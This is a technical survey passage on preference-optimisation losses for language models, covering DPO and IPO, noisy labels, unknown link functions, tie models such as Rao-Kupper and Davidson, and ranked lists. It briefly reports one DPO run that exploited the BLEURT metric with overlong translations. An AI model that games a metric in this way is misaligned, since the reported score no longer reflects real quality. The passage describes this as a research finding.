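| Output | Logistic, any β | Hinge, β = 0.5 | Squared, β = 0.5 | Hinge, β = 5 | Squared, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
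| A | 1 | 0.867 | 0.750 | 0.402 | 0.379 |
| B | 0 | 0.117 | 0.198 | 0.329 | 0.331 |
| C | 0 | 0.016 | 0.052 | 0.269 | 0.290 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained DPO and IPO on this dataset for 18,000 steps. DPO converged to the top output at every regularisation strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when regularisation was strong. Tang and colleagues repeated the test with six losses at β = 1. Only the logistic, exponential and Savage losses ended with a policy that always gave the top output.

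Unanimous preferences are common in data, even though they may be rare among people. If 80% of judges prefer A, three judges chosen at random will all prefer it 51% of the time. When a dataset holds only one judgment for each pair, every observed preference is deterministic. DPO has the opposite effect on an output that loses its only comparison, pushing its probability towards 0. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect this to be the more common problem, since a small dataset contains many outputs that never win.

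They also explain why the two-stage method suffers less. A reward model fitted to unanimous judgments should produce infinite rewards, but in practice regularisation prevents such a close fit, so the policy is trained on finite rewards. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection. Early stopping can help, because the gradient of the logistic loss shrinks as the margin grows. At a margin of 5 it is about 75 times smaller than at 0, so the policy takes a long time to become deterministic.

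With a finite target, a policy can reach zero loss and still rank a pair wrongly, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows for IPO. With β = 0.5, IPO's target multiplies the winner's odds against the loser by exp(2) = 7.39. If the reference policy was 20 times as likely to produce the loser as the winner, a policy trained to zero loss is still 2.7 times as likely to do so. A smaller β would correct this pair, but would also let the policy move further from the reference on all the others.

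### The pull of the reference policy

None of these losses contains a separate KL penalty. Tang and colleagues explain where the pull towards the reference comes from by approximating f near d = 0:

f(d) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) · d + ½ f″(0) · d²

The middle term raises the margin, and the last one penalises departures from the reference in either direction. Every smooth loss in the family therefore resembles the squared loss at the start of training, with β multiplied by f″(0)/|f′(0)|. For the logistic loss this factor is (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2, so near zero the loss behaves like a squared loss with a target margin of 2 instead of 1. DPO therefore needs a larger β than IPO to keep the policy equally close to the reference. The approximation breaks down as margins grow, and it doesn't apply to the hinge loss, which has no curvature at zero.

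The squared penalty also differs from the KL divergence in which outputs it covers. Tang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence has the same gradient as half the squared log-ratio difference averaged over pairs from the current policy, whereas the pairwise loss averages over the dataset's pairs. IPO, like DPO, therefore puts no limit on the probability of an output that nobody has compared. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticises both methods for this, since they constrain only the ratio between two outputs, not each output's own probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique solution only if the dataset's sampler covers every output that the reference policy can produce.

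On a summarisation task, Tang and colleagues found that the squared penalty and the KL divergence rose together while the policy stayed close to the reference, the penalty from about 0.03 to 3 and the divergence from about 0.3 to 30. Further from the reference, the squared penalty was a poor predictor of the divergence.

They then compared the losses on summaries, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model to supply the labels and judge the results. For every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, peaking at a similar height and KL divergence. The squared and truncated quadratic losses peaked near β = 1 and most of the others near β = 10, which fits the prediction that the squared losses pull the policy more strongly toward its starting point. When they used the original human labels and had the language model PaLM 2 judge the results,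 all the losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1 and again performed similarly. The choice of β affected performance on these tasks more than the choice of loss did.

### Wrong labels

The logistic loss gives most weight to pairs where the policy disagrees with the label. This is a weakness when the label is wrong, because a mistaken label that contradicts a margin of 5 receives a weight of 0.993, close to the maximum of 1. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, propose SymPO, which replaces the logistic loss with a symmetric one, for which f(d) + f(−d) equals a constant K. An example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(d)), where K = 1. Its slope is −0.25 at a margin of 0 but only −0.007 at −5, so a label that contradicts a confident policy has little influence.

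Suppose that a fraction ε of the labels are flipped at random. The expected loss on a pair is then

(1 − ε) · f(d) + ε · f(−d) = (1 − 2ε) · f(d) + εK

A pairwise loss f(d) depends on d, the margin by which the policy favors the preferred item. If f(d) + f(−d) is constant, flipping each preference label with probability ε below 1/2 multiplies the expected loss by a positive number and adds a constant, so it doesn't change which policy has the lowest expected loss. For the logistic loss, f(−d) = f(d) + d, so the same noise adds a penalty of ε · d and shifts the optimum.

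Nishimori and colleagues also let the error rate depend on whether the first or the second output is truly better. They argue that unequal rates are equivalent to a single average rate, because swapping the two outputs flips the label. If the first output is better in 80% of pairs, and judges never err on those pairs but err half the time on the rest, the average rate is 0.1. Their example of unequal rates is an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality. This annotator fits their assumptions poorly. If the annotator always picks GPT-4, one of the error rates is 1, but the noise model requires both to be below 0.5. They also assume that errors don't depend on the outputs' content, but errors caused by a preference for one model's style do.

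Their main guarantee is that the trained policy has a higher expected true reward than the reference policy. It requires that most judges prefer the output with the higher true reward, that every pair has some chance of being compared, that the reference policy can produce every output, and that at least two outputs differ in reward. The guarantee assumes unlimited data, and a policy that improves on the reference may still be far from optimal.

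With the sigmoid loss, the expected loss keeps falling as the margin grows whenever p is above 1/2. Even a 51% majority therefore sends the margin to infinity, whereas DPO's margin does this only when judges are unanimous. The ramp loss, a symmetric loss that falls linearly from 1 at d = −1 to 0 at d = 1, reaches its minimum at a finite margin. Both losses gain robustness but lose information, because neither can recover how strongly judges prefer one output.

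Nishimori and colleagues first trained reward models on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where larger digits had higher rewards. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues (HH) and UltraFeedback, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The results in percent, with and without randomly flipped labels, were:

| Test | Labels flipped | Logistic | Ramp | Sigmoid |
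|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, accuracy | 0 | 89.8 | 92.2 | 91.2 |
| Digits, accuracy | 40 | 58.3 | 70.8 | 68.8 |
| HH, win rate | 0 | 84.5 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| HH, win rate | 40 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 82.1 |
| UltraFeedback, win rate | 0 | 60.3 | 61.2 | 63.3 |
| UltraFeedback, win rate | 40 | 55.5 | 59.5 | 60.7 |

The gains are large on digits and modest on language. On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss led by 3 points before any labels were flipped and by 5.2 points after. Errors in the original labels may explain the initial lead. But the language experiments used β = 0.1 for every method, and the best β varies with the loss, so part of the difference may come from tuning.

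### An unknown link function

Even careful judges may not follow the logistic curve. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, tests methods on a simulated judge who is almost indifferent to small differences in reward and decisive about large ones. At the most extreme setting, this judge prefers the better output 56% of the time when the reward gap is 1 and 94% of the time when it is 2. DPO converts these figures into gaps of 0.24 and 2.76, so the second gap appears more than 11 times as large as the first when it is only twice as large.

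Kallus assumes only that the probability of preferring A to B is some increasing function of the reward difference, and that the policy class contains the optimal policy. That probability then depends on the pair only through the difference between the two log-probability ratios, and the data determine the shape of that dependence. Econometricians call this a single-index model.

When the curve is unknown, the data cannot determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and stretching the curve to match leaves the probabilities unchanged. Kallus therefore sets a limit on the KL divergence and rescales the trained policy's log-ratios to reach exactly that limit.

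The data must still determine the rewards up to scale. This takes at least three outputs, because the constraint comes from how the gaps between rewards add up, and two outputs have only one gap. In the running example, the gap of 1 between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, 2/3 and 1/3. If a learner cubed the gaps, they would become 1, 8/27 and 1/27, and would no longer add up. When the data contain a rich enough range of gaps, only multiplying them all by the same number preserves every such sum.

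Kallus proposes three methods:

- Profiled SPO (PSPO) alternates between adjusting the policy and fitting the best increasing curve to the judgments.
- Orthogonalised SPO (OSPO) estimates how often judges prefer the first output at each margin, smoothing over recent data, and uses that estimate in place of the logistic curve. Small errors in the curve have little effect on the policy.
- Ranking SPO (RSPO) avoids estimating the curve. In its practical form, it takes two judgments at a time and applies the logistic loss to the sum of their margins.

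In a simulation with 10 actions and 1,000 preference pairs, all three methods and DPO did well when the true link was logistic. As the link moved away from the logistic curve, DPO got worse, and so did RSPO, though it handled small departures better. PSPO was stable but less accurate, and OSPO did best throughout. Kallus then trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback prompts, using a reward model and the same artificial link to generate the judgments. DPO again got worse as the link changed, while the new methods held up. With only four runs, the results were noisy, and PSPO and OSPO appeared less stable than RSPO. These experiments show that a wrong link can harm DPO, but they don't measure how far real judges depart from the logistic curve.

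A flexible link still assumes that each output has a single score. If the log-odds of A over B and of B over C don't add up to those of A over C, no scores fit all three under the logistic link. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that this mismatch, which it calls triangle-curl, leaves an error that even an unlimited policy class cannot remove.

### When two objectives are the same

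New preference losses appear often, and some are old ones in different notation. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) presents Opal, an algorithm meant to identify these duplicates. Opal breaks each method into three operations on the margin: adding a difference between scores, multiplying by a weight, and applying a function. If the weight depends only on the prompt and the function is strictly monotone, Opal reduces the method to a standard form and compares it with others.

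Of the 33 methods that Gaikwad analysed, 25 reduce to 14 standard forms. The largest group contains DPO, SPPO, Nash-MD, INPO, DNO, APO, RSO, XPO, cDPO and rDPO. IPO and IPO-MD share a form, SimPO and ORPO share another, and SLiC-HF is the only method with its form.

Gaikwad calls methods equivalent if they rank outputs identically and make the same optimal decisions, and notes that their gradients and trained parameters can differ. The worked example for DPO and SPPO shows that their margins match, but leaves out the functions applied to those margins, which can change where training ends. For example, cDPO assumes that each label is wrong with a fixed probability ε, so its loss on a pair that A always wins is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε). With ε = 0.1 this is 2.2, whereas DPO's margin grows without limit. SPPO also differs from DPO, using a squared loss on estimated win rates. The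 ten methods in Gaikwad's largest group share DPO's margin, but they are better read as different algorithms.

The argument that these methods differ only in appearance is strongest for IPO and IPO-MD, which apply the same squared loss to the same margin. But even these two sample pairs differently, since IPO-MD generates new ones during training.

Gaikwad's evidence that some methods are truly different is firmer, because a single counterexample is enough. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, generates several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Two responses with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 end up 2 units apart when they form the whole group. Adding responses with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2 shrinks that gap to about 0.9, although the original two haven't changed. In DPO,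 the margin between two responses never depends on the others in the batch.

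## Pairs judged equal

The losses in the previous section need a winner and a loser, but judges often call a tie when they are allowed to. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The rate rises to 21.1% when the two chatbots win about equally often. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) lists eight datasets of simulated robot movements in which human raters judged 22% to 40% of pairs equal.

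A tie is evidence that the two outputs should have similar scores. A training method can discard tied pairs, count a tie as half a win for each output, or use a preference model in which a tie is a third possible outcome.

### Discarding ties

Discarding ties is common. Chen and colleagues cite the developers of Llama 3, who used DPO to train on pairs in which one response was clearly better and discarded pairs of similar responses. The Qwen2 developers sampled several responses to each prompt and paired the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest, which leaves out most near-ties.

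Discarding ties loses information about how close two outputs are in quality. Suppose ten judges compare A with B, and six prefer A, three call a tie and one prefers B. Without the ties, A wins six to one, and the margin that minimizes DPO's loss is log 6 ≈ 1.79. If there had been 93 ties instead of three, that margin would still be 1.79, even though nearly all the judges found the two outputs equally good.

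### Half a win each way

The simplest way to keep a tie is to give it a label of one half. The loss is then the average of the two losses that the pair would have had if either output had won:

L = −½ · (log σ(d) + log σ(−d))

In *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train a model to rank policies and give this label to two policies that perform about equally well. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes counting a tie as half a win and half a loss as a common heuristic in chatbot rankings.

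The half-label loss is lowest at a margin of 0, where it equals 0.693, and it rises equally in both directions. Its slope is ½ · tanh(d/2), which is 0 at a margin of 0, 0.381 at a margin of 2, and never more than 0.5. A tie therefore pulls the scores of the two outputs together when the policy favours either one, and has no effect when the policy already scores them equally.

*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF trained AIs generalize better* describes two ways to get the same result without changing DPO's code: add the pair to the dataset in both orders, or pick the winner at random. At a margin of 0, the gradients from the two orders cancel exactly, while a random winner still pushes the margin up or down by 0.5 for each tie, and these pushes cancel only on average.

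In the example with ten judges, half-labels give A 7.5 votes and B 2.5, so the best margin falls from 1.79 to log 3 = 1.10. With 93 ties, the best margin would be 0.10.

### A threshold of perception

The Bradley-Terry model gives ties no probability, and half-labels work around this. The Rao-Kupper model, published in 1967, instead extends Bradley-Terry to allow ties by assuming that judges can't perceive small differences.

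The Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to a judge who perceives the true difference d plus some random noise from the logistic distribution, and prefers A whenever the perceived difference is positive. The probability of this is σ(d). Now suppose that the judge only states a preference if the perceived difference is larger than a threshold t. The judge prefers A if the difference is above t, prefers B if it is below −t, and otherwise calls a tie:

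P(A ≻ B) = σ(d − t)

P(B ≻ A) = σ(−d − t)

P(A ~ B) = 1 − σ(d − t) − σ(−d − t)

With ν = exp(t), some algebra turns the last line into

P(A ~ B) = (ν² − 1) · σ(d − t) · σ(−d − t)

When t is 0, ν is 1, so ties have probability zero and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Statisticians call the model with ties an ordered logit with symmetric cutpoints, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes. In 1960, Glenn and David added a similar threshold to an older model with normally distributed noise.

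### Luce's choice axiom

Davidson's model, published in 1970, starts from a rule about ratios instead of a theory of perception. Give each output a strength, λ = exp(r), where r is its reward. Luce's choice axiom requires that A's chance of beating B, divided by B's chance of beating A, equal the ratio of their strengths:

P(A ≻ B) / P(B ≻ A) = λ_A / λ_B = exp(d)

The Bradley-Terry model satisfies this rule, but the Rao-Kupper model does not. Davidson kept the rule and added a second requirement, that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

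P(A ~ B) = 2ν · √(P(A ≻ B) · P(B ≻ A))

These two requirements determine the model. If q is the probability that B wins, then A wins with probability q · exp(d), and a tie has probability 2νq · exp(d/2). The three must add up to 1, which fixes q and gives

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d) + 2ν · exp(−d/2))

P(A ~ B) = 2ν · exp(−d/2) · P(A ≻ B)

Here it is ν = 0 that removes ties and restores the Bradley-Terry model.

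In both models, ν sets how often equally good outputs tie. Chen and colleagues assume that this happens half the time, which requires ν = 3 in the Rao-Kupper model (a threshold of log 3 = 1.10) and ν = 1 in Davidson's. The probabilities are then:

| Margin | Rao-Kupper: A wins | Tie | B wins | Davidson: A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
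| 1 | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 0.711 | 0.246 | 0.043 | 0.534 | 0.393 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.854 | 0.140 | 0.006 |

The models give the same probability of a tie at a margin of 0 and diverge as the margin grows. At a margin of 5, a tie is about eight times as likely under Davidson's model as under the other.

Discarding ties is harmless under Davidson's model but not under the Rao-Kupper model. Under Davidson's model, the remaining judgments still favour A by exp(d) to 1, where d is the true margin, so DPO recovers the correct margin from them. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* describes this as a gate, with one step deciding whether there is a tie and a separate logistic step deciding who wins if there isn't. The Rao-Kupper model doesn't separate in this way. At a true margin of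 2, A wins with probability 0.711 and B with probability 0.043, a ratio of 16.5 to 1, so DPO would fit a margin of 2.80 to the decisive judgments. Discarding ties would then make every preference look stronger than it is, by about half when the margin is small. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses the bias that ignoring ties causes in reward models and proposes a correction.

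### How strongly a tie pulls

Chen and colleagues train a policy with either model by replacing the true difference in reward with DPO's margin. As in DPO, the loss is the negative log-probability of the judgment, which can now be a tie. They call the two methods DPO-RK and DPO-D.

The formulas for the tie probabilities show how much a tie counts. In the Rao-Kupper model, the tie probability is a constant times the probability that A wins times the probability that B wins. After taking logarithms, the products become sums:

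Rao-Kupper tie loss = −log σ(d − t) − log σ(−d − t) − log(ν² − 1)

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so a tie has the same gradient as one win for A plus one win for B. Davidson's model uses the square root of the product instead, so a tie has the same gradient as half a win for each.

As the threshold t approaches 0, the first two terms of the Rao-Kupper loss become −log σ(d) − log σ(−d), which is twice the half-label loss. The constant term grows without limit because the modeled probability of a tie approaches 0, but it does not affect training. Davidson's tie loss also becomes the half-label loss, up to a constant, as ν approaches 0.

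The following table gives the pull towards zero, which is the slope of each tie loss with respect to the margin:

| Margin | Half-label | Rao-Kupper, ν = 3 | Davidson, ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.366 | 0.122 |
| 2 | 0.381 | 0.668 | 0.231 |
| 5 | 0.493 | 0.978 | 0.424 |

All three losses are convex in the margin and differ mainly in how strongly their gradients push the margin toward zero. At a margin of 2, the Rao-Kupper gradient is nearly three times as large as Davidson's.

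The tie models also change the weight on clear wins. At a margin of 2, DPO raises the winner's margin with a weight of 0.119, compared with 0.289 for DPO-RK and 0.269 for DPO-D. Under the tie models, there is still a good chance of a tie at that margin, so a recorded win is evidence that the margin should be larger.

With ν = 1, DPO-D is equivalent to ordinary DPO with half-labelled ties and half the value of β. In Davidson's model, the probability that A wins is then σ(d/2)², and the probability of a tie is 2 · σ(d/2) · σ(−d/2). These are the probabilities for two independent Bradley-Terry comparisons with half the margin, where a tie means that each output won once. The negative log-likelihood is therefore twice the half-labelled DPO loss, minus a constant for each tie.

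The ten judges from earlier illustrate the difference between the methods. Their six votes for A, three ties and one vote for B lead to these best margins:

| Treatment of ties | Best margin |
|---|---|
| Discard | 1.79 |
| Half-label | 1.10 |
| Rao-Kupper, ν = 3 | 1.45 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 2.20 |

Davidson's margin is exactly twice the half-label margin. It is also larger than the margin without ties, because when a model gives ties a high probability, six clear wins out of ten indicate a large difference. If ν is fitted to these ten judgments instead of fixed in advance, Davidson's margin drops to 1.79 and Rao-Kupper's to 1.30. The choice of ν can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

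The right value of ν for real judges is uncertain. If closely matched chatbots on Chatbot Arena are treated as equal, their 21.1% tie rate implies ν of about 0.27 in Davidson's model and 1.5 in Rao-Kupper's, well below Chen and colleagues' settings. These estimates are rough because two chatbots can be equally good overall and still give very different answers to a particular prompt. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) finds that a single ν cannot describe the ties between all pairs of chatbots. It therefore gives each pair its own tie parameter, which combines a contribution from each chatbot to avoid overfitting.

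### Translation and summaries

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of adding tied pairs to the training data. For translation, they used BLOOMZ-mt, a 7-billion-parameter model, to produce 32 translations of each source sentence. They scored these with BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a human one. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English, and about 800 of each for French to English.

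One experiment used a dataset of human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, which had no record of ties. A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was first trained on all the pairs with DPO, and the pair with the smallest margin for each post was then treated as a tie. This turned about 14,000 pairs, or 15% of the data, into ties. Another model, PairRM, judged the trained policy's summaries against human-written ones.

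Plain DPO cannot represent ties, so in those runs each tied pair kept its nominal winner, such as the translation with the slightly higher BLEURT score. The table shows the best result of each method and the lowest KL divergence from the reference policy at which it reached that result. The untrained models scored 61.6 and 37.5%.

| Method and data | Chinese–English BLEURT | KL | Summary win rate | KL |
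|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 | 71.5% | 57.1 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 18.2 | 69.5% | 70.7 |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 11.7 | 68.0% | 12.5 |
| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 13.3 | 71.5% | 54.1 |

The table leaves out one DPO run on clear translation pairs, with β = 0.1, that reached a BLEURT score of 67.7 by exploiting the metric. Its translations were three times as long as the human ones, and its KL divergence was 174.

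Adding ties to plain DPO made the results worse at almost every KL divergence, which supports discarding ties. With a loss designed for ties, the same pairs did not worsen results on Chinese translation, and the policy reached the same score at less than half the divergence. On summaries, DPO-D won 67.2% of comparisons at a divergence of 9.9, compared with 63.7% for DPO on clear pairs at 10.0. But each win rate comes from only 256 summaries, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points, and Chen and colleagues used a single random seed throughout.

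The French results are less favourable. Adding ties to plain DPO lowered its BLEURT score only slightly, from 76.5 to 76.4, and lowered the divergence from 10.7 to 8.5. DPO-RK matched plain DPO's BLEURT score of 76.5, but at comparable divergences its translations were at least 20% longer than the human ones. It also scored lower on BLEU, which counts matching words and phrases, with about 31 compared with 39 for DPO.

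Ties keep the policy close to the reference because their target margin is 0, where the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities is the same as in the reference policy. Half of all pairs in the translation data are ties. Ties have this effect even in plain DPO, because the nominal winners of tied pairs are close to arbitrary and their updates mostly cancel. When Chen and colleagues swapped winners and losers in all the tied summary pairs, DPO's win rate at β = 0.3 changed only from 58.6% to 60.9%, while DPO-RK and DPO-D reached 68.0% and 68.8%.

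DPO-D with ν = 1 is half-label DPO with half the β, so these experiments also show the effect of assigning arbitrary winners to ties. DPO-D at β = 0.8 and plain DPO at β = 0.4 have the same objective except for the labels on the ties. On Chinese translation, DPO-D scored 67.1 at a divergence of 13.3, and plain DPO scored 66.6 at 18.2. Much of DPO-D's advantage over plain DPO with ties may therefore come from not assigning a winner, which half-labels achieve just as well.

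Chen and colleagues also checked whether the policies could recognise ties in 7,960 new pairs of translations, half of them tied. They computed each pair's margin and chose the most probable of the three outcomes. For the Rao-Kupper model, this means calling a tie whenever the margin is between −0.85 and 0.85. At β = 0.1, the accuracies were:

| Method and data | All pairs | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
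|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 60.1% | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 67.0% | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 73.1% | 74.5% | 71.7% |

Calling every pair a tie would have scored 50%. The policy trained only on clear pairs did badly on ties because it usually favoured one of two equally good translations with near certainty. Its margins on tied pairs averaged 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for DPO-RK. The classifier's accuracy fell as β rose, to 58.5% for DPO-RK at β = 1.

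BLEURT scores defined the translation ties in these experiments, and DPO's own margins defined the summary ties, so no ties came from human raters. Chen and colleagues explain that no large preference dataset with human ties existed at the time, partly because instructions to raters usually forbid ties. A metric can give two translations the same score when a human reader would easily prefer one, so these results do not establish that human ties would help as much.

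More recently, *LLMAdBench* (2026) used human ties to train a judge, rather than to train a policy to treat two answers as equally good. It collected human judgments of advertising in chatbot answers and trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict them. The model can output "A", "B" or "tie", so a human tie becomes an ordinary preference for the output "tie" over the other two. In one of the two test conditions, DPO raised accuracy on new judgments from 40.3% to 47.9%.

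### Ties between trajectories

Ties are especially common between robot trajectories, because two unsuccessful attempts may be equally useless. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Type Preference Learning*, give the example of a robot that has to guide a ball to a target. Two attempts in which the ball never reaches the target both have a true reward of zero, but a reward model trained on clear preferences scores them differently.

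Liu and colleagues' method, multi-type preference learning (MTPL), adds the squared difference between the two predicted rewards, d², to the loss when the judge calls a tie. The half-label loss has nearly the same shape close to zero, where it is approximately 0.693 + d²/8. As the difference grows, the size of the half-label loss's gradient levels off at 0.5, while that of the squared loss keeps growing. One badly misjudged tie can therefore have a large effect in MTPL, which may be why Liu and colleagues gave the tie loss a weight of only 0.05 or less.

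The tests of MTPL used ten simulated control tasks, with a program in place of the human judge. The program labels two segments equal when their true rewards differ by less than a tenth of the average reward for a segment of that length. For instance, if the agent averages 500 points in an episode of 1,000 steps, two 50-step segments tie when they are less than 2.5 points apart. The threshold rises as the agent improves, so larger differences in reward count as ties.

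Liu and colleagues added MTPL to PEBBLE and three other reward-learning methods. The average true reward rose in every combination of task and method. Excluding two tasks with extreme results, the mean gain was 27.34%, and the mean gains for individual methods ranged from 12.86% to 37.05%. In one of the excluded tasks, guiding the ball, fewer than 5% of the judgments were clear preferences, so a learner that ignores ties has almost no data. PEBBLE scored 1.25 on this task without MTPL and 677 with it.

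Many of the gains are small compared with the variation between the five runs. On one task, for example, PEBBLE's reward rose from 513 to 535, with standard deviations above 300. The consistency of the gains across 40 comparisons is better evidence than any single figure. Liu and colleagues did not compare the squared loss with half-labels, so the results support using ties but not the squared loss in particular. The program's ties also depend directly on the true reward, which a human judge cannot see.

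Rajaram and colleagues trained reward models on the same human judgments with and without the pairs that people judged equal. They then used the rewards to train policies on simulated walking, hopping and kitchen tasks. The models included the Preference Transformer, which uses a loss from the Bradley-Terry model, and their own method, similarity as reward alignment (SARA).

SARA splits the pairs into a set of preferred trajectories and a set of rejected ones, and trains a neural network to represent the two sets differently, without using a pairwise loss. A trajectory's reward is its similarity to the preferred set. Both trajectories of a tied pair go into both sets, so they do little to distinguish the two sets.

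The normalised scores, averaged over eight runs, were:

| Dataset | Tied pairs | Preference Transformer, with ties | Without | SARA, with ties | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, replay | 38% | 74.5 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 84.4 |
| Hopping, expert | 28% | 89.6 | 59.9 | 80.5 | 80.9 |
| Walking, replay | 23% | 74.4 | 75.1 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Walking, expert | 24% | 109.7 | 110.1 | 108.4 | 108.9 |
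| Kitchen, partial | 22% | 59.5 | 61.6 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 24% | 53.3 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 51.8 |

Ties in the human judgments had no consistent effect. Removing them raised the Preference Transformer's score by 12 points on one hopping dataset and lowered it by 30 on the other, where the standard deviations were 28 and 46, so even the 30-point drop could be largely chance. Its other differences were small. Removing ties changed SARA's scores by at most 1.3 points. This stability, which Rajaram and colleagues present as an advantage, also means that SARA learned almost nothing from up to 38% of the human judgments.

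### Choosing which ties to add

A tie changes the policy only if the policy favours one of the two outputs, so some ties should be far more useful than others. This matters most when a policy has learned to favour the wrong features. For example, if accurate answers in the training data also tend to be longer, DPO may reward length as well as accuracy. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses such features for policies whose scores are weighted sums of features. More data of the same kind does not remove the problem, because length predicts the winner in the new data too.

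Tie training reduces a policy's reliance on a spurious feature by adding pairs of equally good outputs that differ in that feature. Suppose a policy's margin is the difference in accuracy plus w times the difference in length, with w = 2. Two equally accurate answers that differ by one unit of length then have a margin of 2, due entirely to length. The half-label loss pulls this margin towards zero, which it can only do by reducing w.

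*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF trained AIs generalize better* describes an experiment that tested a neural network on data in which the spurious correlations were the reverse of those in training. Accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 ordinary pairs. Tie training improved accuracy, even though the pairs it added were only approximately equal in quality.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) examines how to choose ties when only a few can be used. The simplest rule in the paper is to train on ordinary pairs first, compute the policy's margin on every available tie, and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction. If the spurious differences in the ties follow a suitable normal distribution, the expected benefit of a tie with margin d is proportional to d · tanh(d/2). A tie with a margin of 2 therefore has about 12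 times the expected benefit of one with a margin of 0.5. This is an average, and training on a particular tie can increase the policy's reliance on spurious features because it also changes the weights of other features.

They tested the rule on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with two tasks. In the first, the model had to recommend one of two hotels, and features such as the building's age went along with quality in training but against it in the test. In the second, it had to prefer the safe answer to a question, and the safe answers usually contained more emojis in training but fewer in the test. With 500 ties, the accuracies were:

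| Task | Ties chosen at random | Ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel data, 300 selected ties worked better than 750 random ones. The selection rule can be applied without knowing which features are spurious, but the researchers needed to know this to make the ties. They swapped the misleading hotel details for those of another hotel and deleted the emojis from safe answers. With real preference data, someone would first have to find or write outputs that differ in a suspect feature but are otherwise equally good.

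## Rankings, equivalence classes and preference graphs

A judge or an automatic test often assesses several outputs for one prompt, such as eight attempts at the same programming problem. This produces a ranking, usually with ties, instead of a single preference pair. A training method can split the ranking into pairs and apply any of the losses above, or it can apply a single loss to the whole ranking. Both approaches need a rule for outputs that share a rank.

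### From a ranking to pairs

A strict ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for three outputs and 28 for eight. Ties reduce the number of pairs with a winner. If three of eight answers pass a test, 15 of the 28 pairs have a winner and the other 13 are ties.

Judges may not have compared some of these pairs directly. If a judge reports A ≻ B and B ≻ C, transitivity implies A ≻ C, but this inferred pair is only as reliable as the two judgments behind it. Pairs from one ranking also share outputs, so 28 of them carry less information than 28 independent comparisons.

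The full set of pairs shows where each output ranks. At the start of DPO training, every margin is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. In a strict ranking of eight, the top output wins seven pairs, so its score gets a total upward push of 3.5. The next output wins six and loses one, for a push of 2.5, and so on down to −3.5 for the last. Training only on the best and worst outputs would give the other six no direct push.

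### Ranked lists of trajectories

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung et al., 2024) uses transitivity to get more information from each judgment. Its method, LiRE, sorts short trajectory segments into a ranked list of groups of equally good segments. The rater only answers "better", "worse" or "equal".

The rater places each new segment by binary search, starting by comparing it with a segment from the middle group. If the new segment is better, the search continues among the groups above, and if it is worse, among those below. If the two are equal, the new segment joins that group. With seven groups, three judgments are always enough. Sorting M segments takes on the order of M log M judgments, far fewer than the M(M − 1)/2 needed to compare every pair.

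Choi and colleagues started a new list after every 100 judgments. A typical list held about 47 segments in nine groups and yielded about 1,100 pairs, or 11 for each judgment. A hundred independent comparisons would have covered 200 segments but produced only 100 pairs. LiRE then trains a reward model on all the pairs, using a label of 0.5 when both segments are in the same group.

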